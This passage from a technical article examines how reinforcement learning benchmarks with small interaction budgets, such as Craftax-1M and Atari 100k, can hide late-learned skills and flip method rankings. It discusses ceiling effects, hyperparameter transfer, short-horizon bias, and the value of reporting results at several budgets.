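An agent that mastered every basic achievement and nothing else would have a return of about 11 percent. The strongest agents at one million interactions have reached about 7 percent, including 7.09 percent for the agent that Kim and colleagues presented in May 2026. That is three times the return of the original methods, so the benchmark can still separate agents that learn the basics quickly from those that learn them slowly. But basic achievements alone could account for a return of 7 percent, so it is not evidence of long-term planning.

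Skills that agents rarely get to use have almost no effect on the return. Suppose two agents each reach the dungeon in 0.5 percent of episodes. Once there, one wins a certain fight 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If winning is worth three points, their average returns differ by

3 × 0.005 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.006 points,

or about 0.003 percent of the maximum. The standard error of Kim and colleagues' result, from five runs, was 0.20 percentage points, about 75 times as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so it would take about 28,000 runs just to make the standard error as small as the difference.

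Even this example is optimistic, because an agent that rarely reaches the dungeon gets too little practice to become good at fighting there. The benchmark therefore couldn't reveal that an algorithm is excellent at learning to fight.

The budget also limits how many long games an agent can play. Matthews and colleagues say that successful runs typically take tens of thousands of steps. If each run takes 20,000 steps, a million interactions allow only 50 of them, even for an agent that never dies early.

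Measuring smaller goals can make small improvements visible. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) suggest that the game's achievements may be too sparse to guide an agent to the end. They define 512 goals for the full game, from standing next to a tree to standing next to the final boss, and train agents to pursue whichever goal they are given. Success rates on these goals could show progress between two achievements, but not how well a method learns skills for floors its agents never reach.

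### Results beyond one billion interactions

More experience alone doesn't solve the full game. Matthews and colleagues also trained PPO with memory for ten billion interactions, using four seeds, but the return barely improved and the agent still didn't reach the Gnomish Mines, the floor below the dungeon.

This was surprising because the return was still rising when the billion-step runs ended. In the longer runs, the return again rose faster near the end, starting from about the same level. Matthews and colleagues attribute the late rise to the learning rate, which falls steadily over each run. A return that is still rising when training stops is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would do better.

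Changes to the agent and its training have helped more. In November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* reported an average return of 18 percent for the best agent. The scoreboard now lists PPO with another kind of recurrent memory at 19.5 percent after one billion interactions, although its maintainers haven't verified results from other groups.

Some of the highest returns come from agents that practise on a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that becomes harder as the agent improves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to write the code for modified worlds, based on what the agent can already do. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead. Its agent often starts a practice task with tools and progress like those it has already gained, and some tasks begin with weaker enemies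 and slower hunger.

After two billion interactions, Zhu and colleagues' agent reached 20.7 percent in the ordinary game, compared with 18.5 percent for the same PPO agent without the curriculum. Zhu and colleagues cite 21.5 percent for the best version of Mitsides and colleagues' method. The curriculum's rules rely on knowledge of the game's recipes and floors, so the agent isn't learning from its interactions alone.

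The gain of about two points understates how much the agent's abilities changed. Without the curriculum, it entered the Mines in 5.4 percent of test episodes and never defeated a gnome warrior, one of the enemies there. With the curriculum, it entered in 26.4 percent and defeated a warrior in 20.3 percent.

This skill also appeared very late. In the three main runs, agents first defeated warriors in more than 1 percent of training episodes after about 0.55, 1.36 and 1.40 billion interactions. Even the earliest is about 550 times the Craftax-1M budget.

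Return therefore doesn't reliably show whether an agent has a particular skill, even at large budgets. After one billion interactions, the agent that had learned to fight warriors had the lowest return of the three. Zhu and colleagues also compared two versions of a curriculum written by a language model. The returns were almost identical, at 19.7 percent of the maximum, but agents trained with one version defeated warriors in 17 percent of episodes and agents trained with the other in 2 percent.

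None of Zhu and colleagues' agents unlocked any of the nine very advanced achievements. In February 2026, Bornemann and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no trained algorithm had got beyond the first four of the nine floors. Researchers therefore can't use scores on the deepest floors to compare methods, even with two billion interactions.

### Craftax-Classic and the ceiling effect

Craftax-Classic is much more informative at one million interactions. Returns range from 25.0 to 72.5 percent among the agents in Kim and colleagues' comparison. The benefit of memory is also easy to see at this budget, at almost ten percentage points in Dedieu and colleagues' experiments.

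This is partly because valuable resources are easier to find in the classic game. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that every classic map contains at least one diamond. On the surface of the full game, iron is 1.5 times rarer and diamonds are five times rarer, and some maps have none there.

However, some achievements in the full game are easier than they sound. Its surface measures 48 by 48 tiles, compared with 64 by 64 in Craftax-Classic, so an agent that wanders at random often finds the stairs down. After a billion interactions, most of Zabounidis and colleagues' comparison agents entered the dungeon in 80 to 95 percent of episodes. In Craftax-Classic, agents trained with the same methods collected a diamond in only 35 to 40 percent of episodes. Entering the dungeon earns three points in the full game, while collecting a diamond earns one in either game.

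*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* follows one PPO agent without memory on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion interactions. The table shows how often the agent unlocked four of the achievements and its average success rate over all 22, calculated from the published rates.

| Interactions | All 22 (average, %) | Stone pickaxe (%) | Iron pickaxe (%) | Diamond (%) | Eating a plant (%) |
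|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | 55 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 million | 79 | 93 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 87 | 98 | 74 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 billion | 92 | 100 | 97 | 31 | 20 |
| 100 billion | 94 | 100 | 94 | 42 | 53 |

This agent's settings suited a long run. It had updated its policy only 15 times by the end of the first million interactions, so the first row is weak evidence of what a tuned agent can do. The table is more useful for showing the order in which the agent learned abilities, although a single run can't show how much that order varies.

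At large budgets, Craftax-Classic has a ceiling effect, the opposite of the full game's problem. It is so easy that its scores don't clearly separate strong agents. Matthews and colleagues attribute their return of about 90 percent after a billion interactions to PPO, but their detailed results are for PPO with memory. PPO without memory reaches an estimated 87 percent in the table, so memory makes little difference here, although it matters a great deal in the full game.

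Between 10 and 100 billion interactions, the agent's average success rate rose by about two percentage points, although the agent became more than twice as likely to eat a plant. The average weights 22 achievements equally, so a large improvement on one hard achievement raises it only slightly.

The improvement on diamonds is less certain. All the published rates at 100 billion interactions match multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from 36 episodes. That gives the diamond rate of 42 percent a standard error of about eight points. In a separate test of 10,000 episodes, the agent trained for ten billion interactions already collected diamonds in 35 percent of them.

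The rewards partly explain why this agent didn't reliably collect diamonds or eat plants, so its failure doesn't prove that it couldn't learn to. In 69 percent of the 10,000 test episodes, the agent died by walking into lava. It lost reward when hunger or enemies reduced its health, but not when it died in lava. Once few achievements remained, it could avoid further losses by ending the episode.

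The researchers then trained another agent with a two-point penalty for dying. It stopped walking into lava and did significantly better on both achievements. So the success rates in the original run were low partly because the agent was doing what the rewards encouraged.

The free death by lava matches an error in Craftax-Classic that the developers fixed in version 1.6.0. Before version 1.5.0, another error made it hard or impossible for the first sapling an agent planted to ripen. Researchers who compare agents on these two achievements need to check which version each agent played.

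### Human experts

Kim and colleagues' table of results on Craftax-Classic also includes human experts:

| Player | Return (%) | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 65.0 ± 10.5 | 50.5 ± 6.8 |
| Dedieu and colleagues, slower variant | 69.7 | 31.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 72.5 | 35.6 |

Dedieu and colleagues describe their agent as the first to exceed human performance on this benchmark. That is true of the average return, but both agents score well below the experts on the measure that favours breadth. The experts' return and score are also closer together, which suggests that they succeed more evenly across the achievements.

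The experts almost certainly played the original Crafter, because their average return was published before Craftax-Classic existed. The two games differ only slightly, so this is a minor problem. A bigger problem is that the agents' scores, unlike their returns, include their poor early episodes. The experts were already skilled, so comparing scores puts the agents at a greater disadvantage than comparing returns.

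The gap in score also depends on the budget. After 100 million interactions, the success rates of the PPO agent that trained for 100 billion in total correspond to a return of about 79 percent and a score of about 57 percent, both above the experts' averages. However, this score describes the agent at that point in training and leaves out its early episodes.

None of these comparisons shows that agents have human-level sample efficiency. Testing that would require knowing how many interactions people need to reach a given return, but the human results come from experts whose amount of practice is not reported. An agent that beats them after a million interactions has learned to play well by one measure, but it may have learned much more slowly than a person would.

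The full game has even less human data. Besides the designer's run, Matthews and colleagues have released a small set of recorded games by people of mixed skill, only one of which reaches the end.

A proper comparison would follow people who are new to the game from their first action and count every interaction, including those in failed games. Researchers could then compare human and agent learning curves at 10,000, 100,000 and one million interactions. At five actions a second, these take people about half an hour, less than six hours and about 56 hours, so the first two comparisons would be practical even if few volunteers wanted to play long enough for the third.

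## Whether the best method at one million interactions stays the best at larger budgets

A small budget hides the skills that agents learn late, and it may also favour the wrong agents. A benchmark that stops after a million interactions rewards fast early learning, but some design choices that speed up early learning may lower the level an agent eventually reaches. Because researchers tend to keep and build on whatever scores well, the field may end up with methods that fall behind when more experience is available.

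The harm from choosing methods by their returns at one million interactions depends on how strongly those returns correlate with final returns. Suppose a laboratory tries ten methods whose final returns follow a normal distribution, and keeps the one with the highest return at one million interactions. If early and final returns are perfectly correlated, that method's final return is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5 the advantage halves, and with no correlation it disappears. Choosing this way is worse on average than picking at random only if the correlation is negative.

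If method A beats method B at a small budget but loses to it at a large one, this ranking reversal shows only that the benchmark can miss the best method for large budgets. To show that the benchmark selects bad methods, critics would need evidence that most comparisons reverse.

### How two learning curves cross

Suppose that after n million interactions agent A has a return of 60(1 − e^(−n/0.3)) and agent B has a return of 90(1 − e^(−n/2)). A learns faster, but its return only approaches 60, while B's approaches 90.

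| Interactions | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 | 4 |
| 1 million | 58 | 35 |
| 2.2 million | 60 | 60 |
| 10 million | 60 | 89 |

A benchmark with a budget of one million interactions would rank A far ahead of B, although B overtakes it soon afterwards. At one million interactions, A is gaining about 7 points per million and B about 27, which suggests that B may catch up. A leaderboard omits these slopes. A slope is only a hint of later performance, however, as PPO's ten-billion-step runs on Craftax showed.

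The scoring method matters too. If the benchmark averages return over all of training, as the Crafter score does with success rates, A stays ahead until about 4.9 million interactions. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares several real agents over 200 million frames, and two that use a replay memory, Rainbow and IQN, swap places when the score covers the whole run instead of the last tenth.

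There is good reason to expect some trade-off between learning speed and final performance. For example, adding up more recorded rewards speeds up early learning but lowers final accuracy, which is why BBF adds up fewer of them after each reset. So a design choice that reduces final performance when it stays fixed may do no harm if the agent can change it during training.

NAIT, an agent without a neural network, has a limit that is harder to remove, because it compresses images with a fixed formula. Long and colleagues expect its performance to level off once learning better features matters more than updating values quickly. They ran it for one million interactions with the settings they had tuned for 100,000. On the 26 games of Atari 100k, its median score rose from 0.31 to 0.61 of human level. The median didn't improve after 750,000 interactions, but the mean was still rising. They compared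 NAIT with older agents that had done worse with two million interactions, but not with a strong neural-network agent at one million, so it isn't clear when such an agent would overtake it.

### Small models, large models and regret

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, gives a theoretical reason for reversals. The analysis uses regret, which is the total reward an agent misses over K episodes compared with the best possible policy. Earlier theorists had derived a formula for the regret of a good algorithm in the worst case. Leaving out the length of the episodes and some slowly growing factors, it is

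d√K + √d·I·K

where d is the size of the model, measured as the number of features it uses to estimate values, and I is its approximation error, which measures how far the model is from being able to represent the values it has to learn. The first term is the cost of learning. It is higher for large models, but it grows more and more slowly. The second term is the cost of using an inaccurate model, and it grows by the same amount with every episode.

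For example, a small, inaccurate model might have d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large, accurate one might have d = 100 and I = 0.001.

| Episodes | Regret of the small model | Regret of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 3,162 = 4,162 | 10,000 + 100 = 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 + 316,228 = 326,228 | 100,000 + 10,000 = 110,000 |

The small model is ahead until about 86,000 episodes. By the same formula, the large model starts to lose less reward per episode after about 22,000, but it takes another 64,000 episodes to make up for its earlier losses.

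Korkmaz proves a general version of this. For a large model of any size, there is a smaller, less accurate model whose worst-case guarantee is better below some number of episodes and worse above some higher number. Between the two numbers, the theorem doesn't determine which is better.

This shows that reversals are possible even when a larger model is also more accurate, but it doesn't predict when the learning curves of a particular pair of Atari or Craftax agents will cross. The theory covers models that estimate values as a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its features. It also compares models on the hardest problems for each, and a particular game may be much easier than those.

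### The dueling network on Atari

Korkmaz also tested seven variants of DQN on Atari. One uses the dueling network from 2016, which estimates how good a situation is and how much each action adds to that, then combines the two. C51 and IQN are newer and learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average. The table gives scores for five of the variants after 100,000 interactions, on a scale where 1 is human level.

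| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 |

At one million interactions, the dueling network's median score is more than twice C51's and four times IQN's. At 200 million frames, both have overtaken it.

Korkmaz's explanation is that a distribution takes more data to learn than an average. With k possible outcomes, an agent needs on the order of k/ε² samples to learn their probabilities to within a total error of ε. If two actions differ by only ε in average return, an error of that size can put them in the wrong order. Often it won't, because an agent can get the details of a distribution wrong and still rank the actions correctly by average return. The argument therefore gives the sample size for a guarantee, and agents may need far fewer samples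 in practice.

The dueling network leads on the median but not on the mean, where double Q-learning and C51 score slightly higher, though by little more than the uncertainty in the scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that medians on this benchmark are unreliable without many runs, but the dueling network also has the best score at the 20th percentile, so its lead probably isn't only a result of using the median.

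The settings are a bigger concern. For the small budget, Korkmaz gave every algorithm the settings from DrQ, an agent that adds random shifts of the image to a dueling network. The dueling network was one of the algorithms being compared, and C51 and IQN might have done much better with settings of their own. Long and colleagues cite a median of 0.26 for OTR, a version of Rainbow adapted to small budgets, which is slightly higher than the dueling network's median. Rainbow learns distributions as C51 does, so learning distributions doesn't rule out a good score at 100,000 interactions. But Rainbow also includes a dueling network, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of learning distributions.

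The DrQ paper reported an 82 percent advantage over DER, another such version of Rainbow, but according to Korkmaz it never compared DrQ with a plain dueling network. Korkmaz puts DrQ's advantage over that baseline at only 11 percent, and finds that the dueling network beats a later reimplementation of DrQ by 15 percent. However, Long and colleagues report that DrQ's image shifts raised the median score of an efficient version of DQN from 0.058 to 0.284. If that version already had a dueling network, it should have scored close to the 0.230 that Korkmaz reports for the dueling baseline. Because the two baselines differ by a factor of about four, someone should rerun both before concluding that the image shifts hardly help.

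Korkmaz's main complaint is that researchers assumed the best agents at 200 million frames would also be the strongest baselines at 100,000 interactions, and so compared their new methods with the wrong ones. The reversal is relevant both to this complaint and to the separate one that small budgets select fast learners. But the dueling network is an odd example of a benchmark selecting fast learners, because its inventors developed it for large budgets and, by Korkmaz's account, researchers working on small budgets left it out of their comparisons.

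### A reversal on Crafter

The Atari results concern a budget of 100,000 interactions. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2024), in *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization*, found a reversal on Crafter that starts at exactly one million. They introduced Δ-IRIS, an agent whose world model describes each new frame by what has changed since the previous one. This takes only a few tokens per frame but makes it hard for the model to keep track of the current situation, so they also give it a summary of each full image.

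The table shows average return at three budgets. The maximum is about 22.

| Agent | Network weights | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, largest version | 200 million | 9.2 | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Δ-IRIS | 25 million | 7.7 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| DreamerV3, medium version | 37 million | 6.2 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| Δ-IRIS without image summaries | 24 million | 6.6 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

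On Crafter, the largest DreamerV3 does better than Δ-IRIS at the standard budget of one million interactions, but Δ-IRIS does better from about three million onwards.

The early leader, a large version of DreamerV3, has eight times as many weights as Δ-IRIS, so this reversal goes against the idea that small models win early and large ones win late. Δ-IRIS leads the medium version of DreamerV3, which is closer to it in size, at every budget. Whether a reversal appears therefore depends on which version of DreamerV3 researchers choose for the comparison.

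The image summaries also helped more at the larger budget, adding 1.1 to the return at one million interactions and 5.0 at five million. A researcher working only at the standard budget might have dropped them as an unnecessary complication.

The later gaps, 1.2 and 1.0, are modest but larger than the reported uncertainty. DreamerV3 may also have underperformed here, since its return after a million interactions was 11.7 in other published results. Better settings might have kept it ahead for longer.

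### Settings tuned for one budget

A reversal can come from the settings instead of the algorithm. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied how well settings carry over from one budget to another. They varied 12 kinds of settings in two agents designed for Atari 100k, DER and a retuned version of DrQ, and compared results after 100,000 interactions with results after 40 million frames, which is 100 times as much data. With five seeds per game, the study took about 108,000 training runs.

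To measure consistency, they ranked the values of each setting at each budget, treating values with overlapping results as ties. They then calculated how far each value moved in the ranking, as a share of the largest possible move, and averaged these shares, so a setting whose ranking stays the same scores 0. If three learning rates rank 1, 2, 3 at the small budget and 3, 2, 1 at the large one, the shares are 1, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.67.

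The best settings for 100,000 interactions mostly weren't the best for the longer runs. One of the most sensitive settings was how often the agent updates its network, which researchers had already adjusted in practice. The original Rainbow updates once every four interactions and adds up rewards over three steps, while DER updates after every interaction and adds up rewards over ten. More surprisingly, the ranking of values also changed for a small constant in the Adam optimizer meant mainly to prevent numerical errors.

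Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried more values at the small budget and picked the most informative ones by hand for the long runs. That may have made settings look less consistent than they are, because values that make no difference were less likely to be picked. They also found that changing the game changed the rankings more than changing the budget did. This fits what Voelcker and colleagues saw with two versions of the hopper, so settings tuned on Craftax-1M might fail on another game even at the same budget.

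If settings don't carry over to larger budgets, it is hard to interpret a test that runs a small-budget winner for longer without retuning. A loss could mean that the algorithm has a low performance ceiling or just that it needs a lower replay ratio. Only a low ceiling would support the charge that benchmarks select methods that don't scale.

A small budget can also lead researchers to reject a good idea. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) tested agents that gradually remove the weakest connections from their networks during training. This brought no gain at 100,000 interactions, but at 40 million frames it brought significant gains for the same two types of agent that Obando-Ceron and colleagues used. Without pruning, the DrQ agent got worse as training continued.

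### Short-horizon bias

Tuning on short runs can also bias settings in a predictable direction. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They used a program to tune the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each gradient step, so that the loss, a measure of the network's errors, was as low as possible after a fixed number of steps. Tuning on short runs led to learning rates that were far too small for long ones.

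The loss is shaped like a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Each gradient comes from a small, random batch of data, so the network bounces from side to side as it moves along the valley. Reducing the learning rate stops the bouncing, and the loss drops at once. But the network then barely moves along the floor, where it could make most of its remaining progress. A program that chooses the learning rate based on only the next few steps will therefore cut it too early.

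On an artificial problem of this kind with 1,000 dimensions, a schedule optimized for a whole run of 250 steps ended with a loss of 4.25, while one optimized separately for each step ended at 63.86. Without gradient noise, the two schedules were the same.

They then trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with schedules tuned for between 100 and 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with the 100-step schedule was more than 1,000 times as high as with the 20,000-step schedule. The difference in misclassified digits was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

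Reinforcement learning also has noisy gradients, so an automated search on Craftax-1M could develop the same bias. Even if the search doesn't tune the learning rate explicitly, it can invent an algorithm with a shrinking step size built in. This is an inference from supervised learning, though. Reinforcement learning agents also have to explore and collect their own data, which could raise or lower the best learning rate.

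### Running small-budget winners for longer

The most direct test is to keep training methods that won at a small budget. Schwarzer and colleagues did this with BBF, SPR and SPR's successor, SR-SPR, running all three for one million interactions on 55 Atari games without retuning them. SPR and SR-SPR stagnated, and by the end SR-SPR's advantage over SPR had faded. BBF stayed well ahead of both.

SR-SPR and BBF both showed improvements on Atari 100k. With ten times the data, one improvement nearly disappeared and the other persisted. Two methods are hardly a representative sample, but this result counts against the idea that methods that win at small budgets generally fail to scale.

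Longer training sometimes lowers an agent's score. *DynamAuction* (2026) trained agents to bid in simulated repeated auctions and chose its PPO settings using runs of five million steps. When the same settings ran for 50 million steps, test performance fell. One of the three runs scored 3.59 after five million steps, 3.31 after ten million and 2.61 after 50 million. A method that leads at the original budget can therefore fall behind at a larger one even if its competitor doesn't improve.

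In other cases the winner keeps its lead while the order behind it changes. *RewardFlow* (2026) trained a small vision-language model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with four reinforcement learning methods. It then doubled the number of training steps:

| Method | Success after 100 steps (%) | Success after 200 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardFlow | 49.5 | 70.3 |
| GRPO | 22.9 | 39.1 |
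| GiGPO | 19.8 | 33.6 |
| RLOO | 16.7 | 41.4 |

With twice as much training, RLOO went from last place to second, and the new method's lead over its best competitor grew slightly, from 26.6 to 28.9 percentage points. A large lead is presumably more likely to last than a small one, but doubling the training is only a mild test of whether it does.

*GlyphBench* includes a similar check on the game Snake. A language model learned from groups of either 32 or 512 attempts, with fewer updates for the larger groups. After 25,600 attempts, about four times the original budget, the small groups were still ahead at all three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, their return was 0.824, compared with 0.585 for the large groups. Each of these results comes from a single run.

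No published test seems to have taken the Craftax agents that lead at one million interactions and run them for much longer. *Simulus* and Kim and colleagues both report their Craftax results at one million. Matthews and colleagues tested five PPO-based methods at one million and one billion, but the methods were practically tied at one million, so the results can't show whether a leader at that budget stays ahead.

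The main obstacle to testing this is computing time. Kim and colleagues' agent, which uses a world model, takes about 48 hours per million interactions on Craftax-Classic, so a billion would take five and a half years on the same card. PPO is fast enough, but a comparison requires running both methods. Ten million interactions would be manageable, at about 20 days per run for the agent with a world model and two and a half hours for Dedieu and colleagues' best agent without one. That would show whether the gap between them shrinks.

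### Predicting the end of a curve from its beginning

If researchers could predict final performance from early results, they could keep the small budget and avoid its bias. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried this for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. They measured training in computation instead of interactions and fitted each learning curve with the formula

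R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of problems the model solves after computation C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula separates a method's ceiling from its speed, which a score at a single budget mixes together.

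They found that small batches did better at first but had a lower ceiling than large ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final level. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, with equal computation, a model with 32 billion weights at first led one with 72 billion because it could take more training steps, but the larger model later overtook it.

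However, Khatri and colleagues also write that in many of their comparisons, the better option improved both speed and ceiling. Several popular techniques mainly changed the speed. Overall, the comparisons suggest that methods that perform better early often also perform better in the end, at least in this field, so the stronger form of the criticism is less likely to be true.

The predictions were accurate for methods that trained stably. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. Three identical runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

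Extrapolating from fitted curves probably won't work for a benchmark that stops at one million interactions. Khatri and colleagues mostly predicted two or three times beyond their data, while going from Craftax-1M to Craftax-1B means predicting a thousand times beyond it. They also left out the earliest part of each run because it made the fits less stable, and the first million interactions are the earliest part of a billion-interaction Craftax run.

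### Reporting more than one budget

A reversal at a larger budget doesn't matter to people who can't collect more data. If a robot will wear out after a million interactions, agent A in the example above is the right choice, with a return of 58 against B's 35, even though B would do better with more data. A benchmark with a small budget is a fair test for that situation. Researchers go wrong when they treat its winner as the better learning algorithm in general, or use that winner in a simulator where they could easily collect more data.

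Reporting results at several budgets would serve both groups. Micheli and colleagues needed only three columns of numbers to show that the best method on Crafter changes with the budget. A single long run can provide the scores for every smaller budget, as long as no settings depend on the run's length.

Some methods use settings that depend on the planned length of the run. PPO's learning rate on Craftax falls during training, so an agent one million interactions into a run of ten million differs from one whose run was planned to end at one million. Researchers would need a separate run for each budget. Runs of 100,000, 300,000, one million, three million and ten million add up to 14.4 million interactions, only 44 percent more than the longest run alone. At Craftax's fastest speed, simulating all five takes about a minute.

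Longer runs are becoming practical on other benchmarks as well. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari to run on GPUs and trains PPO agents from images for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single GPU. It suggests runs of up to a billion steps on games where rewards are hard to find, but cautions that there is no universal answer to whether longer training improves an agent.

Faster games help little with agents that have a high replay ratio or a large world model, but researchers can still compare such agents at smaller budgets than the standard one. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that Atari agents already differ clearly after 20,000 or 50,000 interactions, and a BBF run of 40,000 takes about an hour on half an A100. If one agent's lead shrinks steadily between 100,000 and one million interactions, readers have reason to doubt that it will last.

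Researchers who report several budgets also have to decide whether to retune their agents for each one. Keeping the settings fixed tests whether a published agent can run for longer, which is what most users will try. Retuning tests whether the algorithm can make use of more data, but it takes far more compute because each budget needs its own hyperparameter search. On Craftax with PPO, both approaches are practical up to at least ten million interactions.
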